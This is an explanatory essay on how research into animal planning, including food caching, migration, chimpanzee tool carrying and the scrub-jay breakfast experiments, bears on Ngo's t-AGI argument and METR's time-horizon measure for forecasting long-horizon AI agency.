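# What animal planning research implies about when long-horizon AI agency and its risks arrive

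## The forecasting question and the terms it needs

Long-horizon agency is the capacity of an AI system to keep working towards one outcome over days, weeks or months, through many steps and setbacks. Researchers who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues outcomes its developers or users do not want, care about when this capacity arrives. A system that loses track of its goal after an hour can still do harm within that hour, but it cannot carry out a plan that takes months. The record of AI systems working for long stretches is short, so some writers have looked to biology for evidence of how hard the capacity is to build, drawing on humans and on animals that store food, migrate or save tools.

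Richard Ngo (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that he thought coherence over time was a very difficult problem. One reason he gave was that humans still struggle with it, even though he assumed evolution had optimised them hard for it. He did not define coherence, but his examples suggest he meant keeping the many parts of a long piece of work directed at the same goal.

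### The t-AGI scale

The remark supports a scale that Ngo proposed for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He wanted to compare systems with people working under a time limit, instead of asking whether or not a system is an AGI. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it outperforms most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-second AGI would outperform most experts given one second to recognise objects or judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and a one-hour AGI would outperform most experts given one hour to take an exam or write a short article.

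One-day tasks include writing an insightful essay, negotiating a business deal, developing a new app, running a scientific experiment and reviewing a paper. One-month tasks include carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a startup, supervising large projects, becoming proficient in a new field, writing software as large as an operating system and making a scientific discovery. Ngo stopped at one year, when the system would beat humans at basically everything, because he thought longer projects almost always break into parts that people can do without the full context.

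The time in this definition is the time a human takes. Ngo set aside how long the AI takes and how many copies of it run, because he expected the obstacle to be whether the AI could do a task at all.

He had other reasons to think long tasks are hard. The longer a language model works on one episode, the further it strays from its training data. Long tasks also yield less data per year of real time and take more computing power to train on. His forecast of slow progress, which came with dated predictions, could therefore hold even if the evolutionary argument fails.

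Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a task's length doesn't show what a person does with the time. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a human a month, and Byrnes thought AI might manage it soon. But a person who spends a month designing a new kind of lidar, a laser range sensor, builds up a web of concepts that exists nowhere on the internet, and Byrnes expected that language models couldn't do this without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to do so over a shorter period than one would guess without his scale. Byrnes's distinction matters for animals whether or not his forecast is right, since an animal's months may contain very little that is new to it.

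### What evolution had time to work on

One commenter responded to the sentence about evolution by asking whether humans in the ancestral environment needed more than a day's coherence. If they did not, human weakness at long projects would not show that the ability is hard to produce, because natural selection would never have favoured it. Someone replied that they did need it, because people had to plan many months ahead to choose where to live, where to hunt and how to raise children. The same person added that this need was normal for animals long before farming, though it was less clear which animals meet it intentionally.

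Another comment distinguished two kinds of coherence. The first consists of a persistent sense of self, stable attachments and patterns of behaviour, and long-term memory, and selection acted on it for a very long time. The second combines that persistence with abstract thought, as an expert does today when working on something for several months. Humans have had this combination for only about 50,000 years (the commenter's figure, offered without a source), which on this view is too little time for selection to have acted on it. Human trouble with long projects would therefore be poor evidence that month-long agents are much harder to build than day-long ones.

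Laid out in steps, Ngo's argument runs as follows, with the subject of each premise in brackets.

1. Natural selection pushed human ancestors hard towards coherence over long periods. (Evolution)
2. Humans are still bad at it. (Animals, counting humans among them)
3. If an ability stays weak under long and strong selection, it is hard for any optimising process to produce. (Evolution)
4. Training a neural network is enough like selection for the difficulty to carry over. (AI)
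5. So AI systems will manage month-long work well after they manage day-long work. (AI)

The replies bring in three more premises, though nobody in the thread stated number 7 outright.

6. Many animals provide for needs that lie months ahead, and did so before there were people. (Animals)
7. They do it without human-level abstract reasoning. (Animals)
8. Month-long human work requires persistence and abstract reasoning together, and selection has acted on the combination only briefly. (Evolution)

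If animals have long needed to prepare for distant months, then the selection pressure that Ngo assumed was real and old, which supports his argument. But many animals meet that need with brains far smaller than human ones. This weakens his argument, because an ability found in squirrels and small birds does not look especially hard to evolve.

The point about 50,000 years weakens Ngo's inference more. The inference works only if "coherence" means the same thing in the claim that selection favoured it and the claim that people lack it. If selection favoured ancestors who stuck with a mate or a territory, and modern people fail at finishing operating systems, that failure shows little about how well selection produced the coherence it favoured.

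Even so, this removes a reason to expect long-horizon agency late but gives no reason to expect it early. Expecting it early would require evidence that persistence and abstract reasoning are separable, and that persistence is easy to add to a system that already reasons well. How long ago an ability evolved does not settle how easy it is to add. Animals could see well long before anyone wrote software, yet poor perception still limits AI systems. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what these systems can do, estimated that the tasks they can handle are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen than for software and research work, with poor perception as one cause.

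### Planning, goal-directed behaviour and associative learning

What the animal cases contribute depends on what produces the behaviour, and here everyday talk of animals "planning for winter" runs several things together.

Planning means choosing an act now by representing a future situation in which it will matter. Someone who has just finished a large dinner and buys coffee for the next morning is planning. She does not want coffee now and cannot see the empty tin at home, but she buys it because she is thinking of breakfast. An observer who sees only the purchase cannot be sure she is planning, since she might buy coffee whenever she passes the shelf. Animal researchers face the same problem. A crow that picks out a tool it will use later may be imagining that use, or it may just value that tool more than the other objects on offer. According to *New Caledonian crows plan for specific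 future tool use*, two decades of sustained work had produced no consensus on whether animals can plan for specific future situations.

Researchers also disagree about how strict the criteria for planning should be. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* describes one school that traces planning solely to episodic memory, the capacity to revisit particular past experiences and so to imagine oneself in future ones. Under the even stricter Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans act for a future need that they do not feel now.

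*Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* defines planning by persistence instead: an animal plans if it follows a self-determined goal over a longer period, even if hunger diverts it for a while. Someone can plan ahead without this persistence. The woman with the coffee planned in a second and need not have thought of it again until breakfast. The orangutan researchers expect planning in only some animals, because large brains use a lot of calories and because innate rules or associative learning may work nearly as well, even for long-distance migration.

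Behaviour is goal-directed if it changes when the value of its outcome changes, or when it no longer affects whether that outcome occurs. A commuter who takes a longer route to buy bread at a bakery is goal-directed if she drops the detour once she no longer likes bread, or once the bakery starts delivering to her door. If she keeps taking it anyway, the detour has become a habit.

Psychologists test for both kinds of change in the laboratory. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the first test, outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then pairs the pellets, away from the lever, with a drug that makes the rat ill, and later lets it press again without giving it any pellets. A rat that presses less must be using its memory of the pellets and its new dislike of them. A rat that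 keeps pressing for food it would refuse is acting out of habit. In the second test, contingency degradation, the experimenter gives the reward whether or not the animal presses. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that pressing usually declines.

Failing the devaluation test does not prove that an animal is acting from habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that a goal-directed act will look like a habit if the experimenter has not actually made the outcome less valuable to the animal.

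An animal can be goal-directed without looking far ahead. In one experiment from Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn pellets only while a thirty-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded responses, they still pressed less once the pellets had become repellent, which shows that they were goal-directed over a span of seconds. The definition also doesn't mention brains or mental images, so the same test can be applied to an AI system by checking whether its behaviour changes when the outcome loses its value.

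Associative learning strengthens links between stimuli, acts and rewards, and it requires no representation of a future event. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) gives the example of a dog that learns to lift its paw at the word "shake" because food follows. After enough repetitions the word becomes rewarding in itself, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. The dog will then learn other behaviour whose only result is hearing the word. Such links can build up backwards from the food, one step at a time, until the animal does something that leads to food several steps later, without representing that future food.

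Goal-directed behaviour and associative learning are compatible. Bouton, for example, describes the goal-directed rat as having associated its response with the outcome. But animal researchers disagree about whether planning or associative learning explains a given act that benefits the animal later.

### Delay, duration of pursuit and time horizon

A squirrel stores food for use months later, and an AI system may be able to do a month's work, but these months measure different things. Delay is the time between an act and the payoff it serves. Duration of pursuit is the elapsed time over which an animal or AI system keeps working towards one outcome. Time horizon is a measure of AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a system is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually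 50%.

Fox squirrels bury most of their nuts in autumn and winter and dig them up through the spring, sometimes into summer, so the delay can run to half a year, though each burial is brief. For *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014) filmed squirrels on the University of California's Berkeley campus and found that a burial took about 21 seconds in autumn and 42 in summer. Carrying a hazelnut to its spot added about half a minute.

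The duration of pursuit is harder to state because it depends on whether the goal is one nut or the whole winter store. For one nut it is about a minute. For the store it is months, since a single squirrel can bury up to 3,000 nuts in a season, according to Scientific American's *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?* The work also continues after burial. *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (Robin and Jacobs, 2022) describes radio-tagged acorns that were moved several times after their first burial, presumably by a grey squirrel.

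The right figure depends on whether anything in the squirrel links those thousands of burials to a single outcome. A seasonal cue could keep the squirrel burying food without any such link. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* notes that black-capped chickadees, small North American birds that also hide food, store more when the days grow shorter. A bird can respond to day length without anticipating winter.

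A squirrel has no time horizon in METR's sense, but if we applied the measure anyway, storing food for winter would probably count as a very short task done thousands of times. METR likewise treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A squirrel's burials also depend on earlier ones, though much less than the steps in debugging do. Robin and Jacobs report that captive grey squirrels preferred to store kinds of seed they had not stored yet, and that wild fox squirrels grouped their nuts by species.

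A software project might take a skilled programmer a month, which METR counts as 167 working hours. An AI system that succeeds on half of such projects has a time horizon of one month. It may work on each for far less than a month, because AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, the duration of pursuit would be about 33 hours. The delay varies from act to act. A test shows within seconds whether a line of code works, while an early choice of database may not prove good or bad until near the end of the project.

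A one-month time horizon is also much easier to reach than a one-month AGI. Ngo's definition requires a system to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's time horizon requires only a 50% chance of success on tasks drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR is wary of month-long figures because all of its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration.

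Ngo's t and METR's time horizon are both measured in human working time, so they track how much connected work a system can do, regardless of how long the system itself runs. A squirrel that buries food in October and eats it in March has bridged a long delay with very little connected work. The strongest animal evidence against Ngo's argument would be animals that pursue a single outcome for weeks through varied actions that build on each other.

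## Behaviour that spans weeks or months in wild animals

### Storing food for the winter

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow that lives in the mountains of western North America, may come closest to pursuing one outcome for months. Each autumn a single bird hides tens of thousands of conifer seeds, which it eats in late winter and spring when other food is scarce. It has a long bill for prising seeds out of cones, a pouch under its tongue for carrying them and a very accurate memory for places (McLaren, Tomback and colleagues, 2023, *Clark's nutcracker forest community visitation*). According to *Behavioural and neural bases of orientation*, wild nutcrackers can return to their stores 7 to 11 months after making them, a delay that can exceed the fox squirrel's half a year.

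A nutcracker might find its seeds again without remembering where it put them, by favouring the same kinds of spot when it hides food and when it looks for food. *Identifying signals of memory from observations of animal movements* describes how the biologists Russ Balda and Al Kamil tested this. They made captive nutcrackers store seeds in places the birds did not like, and the birds still returned to them. Captive nutcrackers can remember their storage sites for at least nine months.

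Remembering a place is also different from remembering the act of hiding food there. A nutcracker could recognise a spot as familiar when it sees it, or recall the spot from far away and fly there. *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* notes that nutcrackers can store seeds up to 32 kilometres from their home range, and that flying so far in search of somewhere familiar would waste energy. Recall is therefore probably more important for them than for most tits, which search a winter territory in flocks. But both kinds of memory concern the past, so a bird that remembers its caches perfectly in March may not have been thinking about March when it hid the food in October.

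Researchers know more about what triggers food storing in small birds than in nutcrackers. Shortening days are one trigger in chickadees, and *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* also points to corticosterone, a stress hormone that helps the body draw on its energy reserves. A moderate rise in corticosterone makes mountain chickadees store more and eat more, so storing seems to increase with something close to present hunger. In the laboratory, coal tits stored peanuts soaked in bitter quinine, and the researchers concluded that the decision to store is compulsive and automatic. That may be too strong, since the birds later ate some of the bitter nuts when they had nothing else.

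Nutcrackers adjust to changes in the cone crop. They move from one kind of conifer to the next as the cones ripen. If whitebark and limber pines produce few cones, they gather on ponderosa pine and Douglas-fir, which ripen later, and if every crop fails they may leave the region. Schaming (2015), in *Population-Wide Failure to Breed in the Clark's Nutcracker (Nucifraga columbiana)*, found that none of the nutcrackers at a site near Yellowstone bred in two years out of five. Both years had deep snow in early spring and followed autumns with about 8 cones or fewer per whitebark pine. The autumns before breeding years had at least 20 per tree. Schaming suggests that the birds may have used the amount of stored seed available as a cue for whether to breed.

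Canada jays, which also live on stored food in winter, adjust too. *Fecal DNA metabarcoding helps characterize the Canada jay's diet* reports that they switched from their stores to fresh food during a record warm spring in Alaska. But they don't seem to make up fully for spoilage. Much of their stored food is perishable, and *Autumn freeze-thaw events carry over to depress late-winter reproductive performance* links repeated freezing and thawing in autumn to lower breeding success months later.

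The bird could be making each of these adjustments in response to something it perceives at the time, such as bare trees, deep snow, a shortage of stored seeds or the first insects. It need not have foreseen the problem when it stored the food. *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids* (Daw, Beheim and Wascher, 2025) notes that food storing has evolved repeatedly, in invertebrates as well as vertebrates. This fits the view that providing for distant months is not hard to evolve, but it may evolve without foresight.

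### Migration and hibernation

Balda and Kamil, in *Linking Life Zones, History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, list migration and hibernation among the other ways animals cope with a cold season. An animal that fattens for hibernation carries its store in its body, so it doesn't have to remember where it is. It also doesn't need to notice that winter is coming. In the mid-twentieth century, the physiologists Pengelley and Fisher kept golden-mantled ground squirrels at a constant temperature with twelve hours of light every day. The squirrels still fattened and hibernated, on a cycle of a little under a year. In the wild, the changing seasons keep this internal clock on time, and food and temperature can shift the dates. *Seasonality Directs Contrasting Food Collection Behavior and Nutrient Regulation Strategies in Ants* cites evidence that certain mammals and birds also change how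 they collect food with the season, even when food is unlimited.

Day length and an internal clock also prompt many birds to migrate. What a migrating bird must remember depends on its age. The Dutch biologist A. C. Perdeck showed this in the 1950s by catching thousands of starlings in the Netherlands during their autumn migration and releasing them in Switzerland. Young birds on their first journey kept to the direction that would have been right from the Netherlands, and many ended up in southern France and Spain. Adults that had made the trip before tended to turn towards their usual winter range, around northern France and southern England.

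A young starling can thus complete a long journey by following an inherited direction, without knowing where it is going. The adults are more interesting here because they corrected for a displacement that starlings would not normally experience, apparently using what they had learned on earlier journeys. Their behaviour was flexible and directed at a distant destination, but it falls short of planning for winter, since a bird can head for a remembered place without representing what will happen when it gets there.

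### Cases offered as plans

Some primate behaviour looks more like deliberate preparation, but over much shorter delays. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo, fish for termites with plant stems whose ends they fray into a brush. For *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Stephanie Musgrave and colleagues reviewed a year of remote-camera video from termite nests, along with footage of chimpanzees collecting honey and water. They could establish where the tool came from in 337 cases.

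The chimpanzees had brought 190 of the 239 fishing stems with them, but only 8 of the 42 heavy sticks they use to punch through soil to underground nests. The heavy sticks last for weeks or months, and the chimpanzees usually picked up one already lying at the nest. They never took one to a nest above ground, where it would have been useless. Musgrave and colleagues infer that a chimpanzee sets out for a particular type of nest and equips itself accordingly.

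The cameras rarely caught the start of a journey, so nobody knows how far the chimpanzees carried most of these tools. The researchers found suitable stems within 20 metres of 33 of the 37 nests they surveyed, although the chimpanzees did not always use the nearest ones. At Mahale in Tanzania, chimpanzees usually make ant-fishing tools close to the ants, but one carried a tool for about 70 metres. Distances like these suggest a delay of minutes between getting a tool and using it.

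The main rival explanation is that the chimpanzee sees the nest, wants termites and then looks for a stem. Musgrave and colleagues reply that in some clips the undergrowth hid the nest from where the chimpanzee came into view, and that chimpanzees at the site carry tools from one termite nest to another. They still class this as planning for a present need, hunger. The durable sticks don't show planning over months, because a chimpanzee that finds a stick at a nest need not have left it there for later use.

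Chimpanzees in Taï National Park, in Côte d'Ivoire, provide better evidence over a longer delay. *What animals do not do or fail to find* (Janmaat, 2019) describes a study that followed five females for 275 days in periods when fruit was scarce. Figs are popular in the forest and disappear quickly. The females left their sleeping nests earlier when breakfast was figs, but only if the fig trees were far away, so they reached distant figs at about the same time of day as nearby ones. They also nested more in the direction of the next day's breakfast when it was figs or other short-lived fruit. The delay between choosing where to sleep and eating is therefore about one night.

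Janmaat argues that the females got up early to reach figs, rather than happening to get up early and finding figs that late risers missed. Late risers did not check fig trees before they ate elsewhere, and females travelled faster towards figs than towards other food. The early risers were also skittish as they walked along the dark forest floor, where leopards hunt, so they probably had a reason to leave early.

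A rival explanation for the position of the nests is that animals sleep near where they last ate. Baboons in Mozambique may do this. *Predictors of Baboon Sleep Site Selection in Gorongosa National Park* reports that they slept closer to the last resource they had used than to the first one they visited the next morning. This habit alone would not explain why the position of the chimpanzees' nests depended on the kind of fruit they ate at breakfast.

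Orangutans give observers an unusual advantage because the males announce where they are going. Sumatran males with large cheek pads face one direction throughout each call, and their calls carry for more than a kilometre. For *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, van Schaik, Damerius and Isler compared the direction of calls by 15 males with the direction the males later travelled. If the two were unrelated, the angle between them would average 90 degrees.

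For eight hours after the first spontaneous call of the day, the angle was significantly smaller than that. After spontaneous calls at bedtime, it stayed smaller until four o'clock the next afternoon, about 22 hours later, even though the males often made a detour in the morning, probably for food. When a male spontaneously called again during the day, the new call predicted his travel better than the old one did, which suggests he had changed his plan and was announcing the change.

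The male may only be holding a compass heading, with no particular place or need in mind. Van Schaik and colleagues concede that they can't tell how the males find their way, but argue that this doesn't matter because the male keeps to a direction he chose himself, despite distractions and a night's sleep. That satisfies a definition of planning based on persistence, but an animal can keep to a heading without any representation of what lies at the end of it. The result also depends heavily on one animal, since the dominant male gave 30 of the 41 spontaneous bedtime calls.

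The best-known case is Santino, a chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden who stockpiled stones to throw at visitors (Osvath, 2009, *Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee*). A keeper watching from a hiding place saw him take stones out of the moat and pile them on the side facing the public. According to Scientific American's *Planning of the Apes*, he collected the stones before the zoo opened at ten and threw them at around eleven, so the delay was a few hours at most. Later he broke pieces off the concrete in his enclosure and added them to the piles.

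Santino was calm when he gathered the stones and agitated when he threw them. Osvath took this as evidence that Santino was preparing for a state he was not yet in, which would count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Critics pointed out that nobody had recorded how the first piles formed. Santino might have moved the stones for some other reason, found them handy when visitors arrived, and repeated what had worked.

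Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, reply that even if the habit began by accident, that would not explain why Santino went on to make his own missiles. They also watched him at the start of the 2010 season. Three times he made a show of aggression and got ready to throw, but he gave up each time the guide moved the visitors back. About three hours later he strolled towards the group, stopped to bite into an apple and threw without warning. The next day, after another group had left, he carried hay out from the indoor enclosure and used the heap to hide missiles close to where visitors would stand.

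Santino's use of hay to hide missiles is the strongest part of the case for planning, because he had apparently never hidden missiles before and so could not have learned from earlier rewards for doing so. But he was one captive animal with a lot of free time, and the first hiding could have been luck. Hiding missiles later became his preferred method, and these later cases are less likely to be luck, but learning could explain more of them.

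### What watching an animal cannot settle

Behaviour that lasts for months mostly follows internal clocks, hormones and conditions the animal can perceive at the time. The cases with better evidence of flexible planning span a few hours to about a day. *Wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) exploit tortoises (Kinixys erosa) via percussive technology* describes another case in this range, in which a male left half a tortoise in the fork of a tree in the late afternoon and fetched it the next day.

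Some animals are partial exceptions. Nutcrackers combine months of delay with precise memory and a good deal of adjustment, and experienced starlings can correct their route. Janmaat also followed one Taï female over three years and found that she was more likely to inspect a tree if, in earlier years, she had fed there often or it had carried a lot of fruit. Her memory spanned years, but she used it to decide whether to look for fruit she could eat that day. None of these cases shows a wild animal changing what it does now because of a particular situation it expects weeks later.

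The gap in the evidence between a day and a season may partly reflect how people study animals. Van Schaik and colleagues followed each orangutan for at most ten days in a row, and they think they could recognise the males' plans only because the males announced them. A plan for the next month would be very hard to spot this way. In 2019, Janmaat counted seven studies that had looked for planning for a future motivational state in captive chimpanzees, and only one in wild chimpanzees.

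The main problem is that a plan and a chain of cued acts can produce the same behaviour. Longer observation would help, but it would not solve this. Suppose that ripe cones prompt a nutcracker to fill its pouch, a full pouch prompts it to bury seeds, and months later hunger and a familiar slope prompt it to dig. To an observer, the bird would look the same as one that was thinking about winter when it buried the seeds. In an ordinary year the cues arrive in the right order, and natural selection has favoured birds that respond to them in ways that help them later. Learning can have a similar effect within one lifetime. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, describe one account in which a jay digging up food recalls how it stored that food and repeats whatever turned out well.

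Fieldworkers can rule out some of the cues. At Taï, Janmaat's team recorded when chimpanzees looked up into trees that had no fruit, since neither the sight nor the smell of fruit could have prompted them. Of the trees they inspected, 38% were empty, and they were more likely to check an empty tree if it belonged to a species whose trees tend to fruit at the same time. Janmaat also looks for behaviour that depends on several conditions at once, such as leaving early only for figs that are far away. The more conditions an animal has to combine, the less likely it is to have met that exact combination before and learned a habit for it.

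These methods make it less plausible that a simple cue explains the behaviour, but Janmaat accepts that someone can always propose another explanation afterwards. To tell a plan from a response to present conditions, a researcher needs a situation in which the two lead to different acts. One example is a bird that is full of one food now but will need it tomorrow. Such situations are rare and hard to recognise in the wild, but an experimenter can set them up.

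## Experiments on food-storing birds

### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

In 1985 the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler proposed that only humans act for a need they do not yet feel. On this view, other animals may do things that help them later, but only because of a present need or a fixed pattern of behaviour. In *The evolution of foresight*, the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis make the broader claim that only humans have mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones.

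The hypothesis is about needs, so a long delay does not refute it. A hungry animal could spend a week preparing a meal and still be acting on its present hunger. An animal that stored food for the evening just after eating its fill would be a better counterexample, unless instinct explained its behavior.

Jays store food without any training, which made them look like good subjects, but storing alone proves little about planning. Western scrub-jays, North American members of the crow family, hide stones if they have no suitable food. They also keep storing when they never get anything back (*No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*). Experimenters therefore look at what a jay stores and where. Scrub-jays are flexible about these choices. If they can store in two places and are only ever rewarded for using one, they soon learn to use it.

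Evidence also suggested that jays have the kind of memory that planning might draw on. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, in which scrub-jays learned that wax worms, which they prefer, go bad while peanuts keep. The birds then hid both. They searched the worm sites much more after 4 hours than after 124, so they had kept track of what they hid, where, and how long ago.

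In *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Davies and Clayton (2024) call this ability "episodic-like" because nobody can check whether a bird consciously relives the event. They also point out that people who lose their memory of past events through damage to the hippocampus, a brain region, often cannot imagine their own future either. If the two abilities depend on each other in birds too, a jay that remembers particular past events might also be able to anticipate future ones.

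### The breakfast experiment

Raby, Clayton and colleagues tested this at Cambridge in 2007 with eight scrub-jays and three connected rooms. The procedure had four steps.

1. In the evening the bird ate powdered pine nuts, which it could not store. It then had no food overnight.
2. In the morning the experimenters shut the bird in one of the two end rooms for two hours. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. Afterwards the bird could eat freely for the rest of the day.
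3. They repeated this for six days, so that the bird could learn which room was which.
4. On the sixth evening they gave the bird whole pine nuts and let it store them in both end rooms, for the first and only time.

The jays stored an average of 16.3 nuts in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. Pendleton and Clayton (2026) report a p-value of 0.02 in *Time in mind*, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about one time in fifty if the birds had no preference.

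Testing the jays on a single evening is the best feature of the design. The jays had never stored or recovered anything in these rooms, so they could not be repeating a choice that had worked before.

In a second experiment, the birds got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and kibble in the other. When they got both foods one evening, they stored more peanuts in the kibble room and more kibble in the peanut room. A bird might store more food in a room where it has been hungry because being there makes it hungry again, but that does not explain why the birds stored more of the food each room had lacked at breakfast.

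Suddendorf, a critic of earlier experiments, called the jay experiment the first test "to make a strong case" for animal planning, Milius reported in Science News. Suddendorf and Clayton agreed that it did not show that jays imagine the future as people do. According to Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds*, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth regarded the jay tests as the first in any animal to meet the definition of planning.

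Shettleworth later suggested a simpler explanation, which other researchers call the compensatory caching hypothesis. Jays may tend to store a food in places they do not associate with it. This would spread each kind of food widely, so a thief raiding one kind would find less of it in any one place. Amodio and colleagues cite some support from the field. American crows carry walnuts up to two kilometres before storing them, and observers never saw them store any near the source trees. A jay with this tendency would put pine nuts in the room that had never had any and peanuts in the kibble room. It could do this by remembering past mornings, without thinking about the next one.

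### Separating what a jay wants now from what it will want later

The breakfast experiment also did not control for the jays' appetite at the time of storing. A jay that stores pine nuts in the evening may want pine nuts then, in which case only its choice of room concerns the future.

Two later experiments dealt with this by using specific satiety, in which an animal that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it but will still eat others. An experimenter can therefore make a bird tired of peanuts when it stores food and tired of a different food when it retrieves what it stored. A bird that follows its present appetite will then store the food it won't want later.

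Correia and colleagues (2007) tested two groups of scrub-jays. Both groups filled up on one food before storing. Before recovering their stores, one group filled up on the same food again and the other on a different food. The researchers reported that the birds stored what they would want at recovery, even when they had little desire for it while storing.

Suddendorf and Corballis objected, according to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. This matters because the experiment compared two groups of birds, which could differ in what they stored even if the birds whose appetite was about to change showed no preference for the food they would later want. Such a difference would suggest that the conditions at recovery affect what jays store, but it would not show that a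 jay puts its future appetite ahead of its current one.

Cheke and Clayton (2012) gave four Eurasian jays two boxes of different colours to store food in, and compared each bird with itself. The jays would get the boxes back at different times, each time after filling up on a different food, so the better food to store depended on the box. Lucy Cheke explained in *Clever Eurasian jays plan for the future* (2011) that scrub-jays in earlier work might just have worked out which foods keep well. Storing food by that rule would not help here, yet the jays came to store in each box the food they would want when they got it back, including food they had just eaten their fill of.

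But the birds in both experiments stored and recovered food several times, so they could simply have learned to repeat whatever worked the first time. Amodio and colleagues call this explanation the mnemonic association hypothesis. It requires a good memory, because the bird must link a reward to something it did long before.

Learning from recovery can explain the satiety results but not the breakfast results, which compensatory caching can explain. Amodio and colleagues point out that the two explanations together cover every positive result published up to then. A positive result from birds that are full of the relevant food and have only one chance to store it would be much harder to explain this way.

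### Later tests with Canada jays and Eurasian jays

*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) reports that Canada jays given a version of the breakfast test stored food where food was usually available. This is the opposite of what the scrub-jays did and of what compensatory caching predicts. Canada jays seem more likely than scrub-jays to pass the test, since they depend on stored food to get through northern winters. The researchers suggest that the field should re-evaluate "complex cognition" as an explanation of how jays store food.

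The Canada jays may have come to like the room where they were fed, or they may have treated a place that reliably has food as a good place to store more. In *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that captive birds chose to store food in conifers, which help preserve it, took measures against thieves, and adjusted the balance of nutrients in what they stored. But they failed to prepare for a food shortage over a short period.

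In the breakfast experiment, planning and compensatory caching lead to the same behaviour, because the room that lacked a food in the past is also the room that will lack it tomorrow. In 2021, Amodio, Clayton and colleagues changed the food in each room according to a regular pattern, so that the two would lead to different behaviour.

Each Eurasian jay visited one of three rooms every morning for nine days, in the order A, B, C. The food alternated daily between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts. About three hours after the ninth visit, the bird got whole nuts of both kinds and could store them in any room. The table shows the predictions for a bird that began with peanuts in room A.

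| Room | Food on its three visits | Food due at the next visit | Compensatory caching: store more | Planning: store more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias (day 10) | macadamias | peanuts |
| B | macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | peanuts (day 11) | peanuts | macadamias |
| C | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias (day 12) | macadamias | peanuts |

A compensating jay stores whichever food the room has had less often. A planning jay works out which food the room will have next time and stores the other one. The researchers also considered a jay that plans only one day ahead, which would store peanuts in room A and nothing elsewhere.

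Neither planning nor compensatory caching explained the birds' choices well. The researchers compared thirteen statistical models, and the best one, with a probability of 0.997, assumed that each bird followed its own taste in nuts and ignored which room it was in. The best planning model had a probability of 0.0014 and the best compensatory model 0.00001. If one bird, Lisbon, which stored as a planner would, was excluded, compensatory caching ranked above planning, but both were still far behind the leading model.

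The researchers suspected that the task was too complicated, so they simplified it for a second experiment, which they registered in advance. This time the birds found either their favourite nuts or an empty bowl. An even spread over the three rooms again fitted best, with a probability of 0.72. Quito, for example, stored 9, 8 and 8 nuts. Compensatory caching had a probability of 0.16 and planning 0.002. Three of the six birds stored nuts in ways at least partly compatible with compensation, so this experiment is stronger evidence against planning than against compensation.

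This doesn't clearly refute the 2007 result. The species was different, and each visit lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours. The birds also lived in a group and could see others using the same rooms. More importantly, the researchers doubt that a wild jay would ever meet places where food comes and goes on a cycle of two or three days. A jay might foresee that a room will be empty if it always is, but still be unable to follow this pattern. One weakness of the planning hypothesis as it stands is that it doesn't specify how complicated a pattern the bird should be able to handle, so its defenders can always say that a failed test was too hard.

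### What eight birds can show

The small number of birds affects both the original result and the failures to repeat it. Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, which here means the average difference between the two rooms divided by how much that difference varied from bird to bird. In the breakfast experiment the test statistic, t, was 3.01. For a design that compares each bird with itself, dividing t by the square root of the number of birds gives the effect size:

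d = 3.01 / √8 ≈ 1.06

An effect of 1.06 standard deviations is very large for a study of behaviour, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only eight birds. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9, so the data are compatible with anything from a barely noticeable tendency to a very strong one.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. With eight birds and the usual threshold of p < 0.05, power reaches 80% only for effects of at least about 1.2 standard deviations. If the true effect were exactly 1.06 standard deviations, roughly one in four faithful repetitions with eight birds would fail to detect it. If it were 0.5, about three in four would fail, and an experimenter would need 34 birds to reach 80% power.

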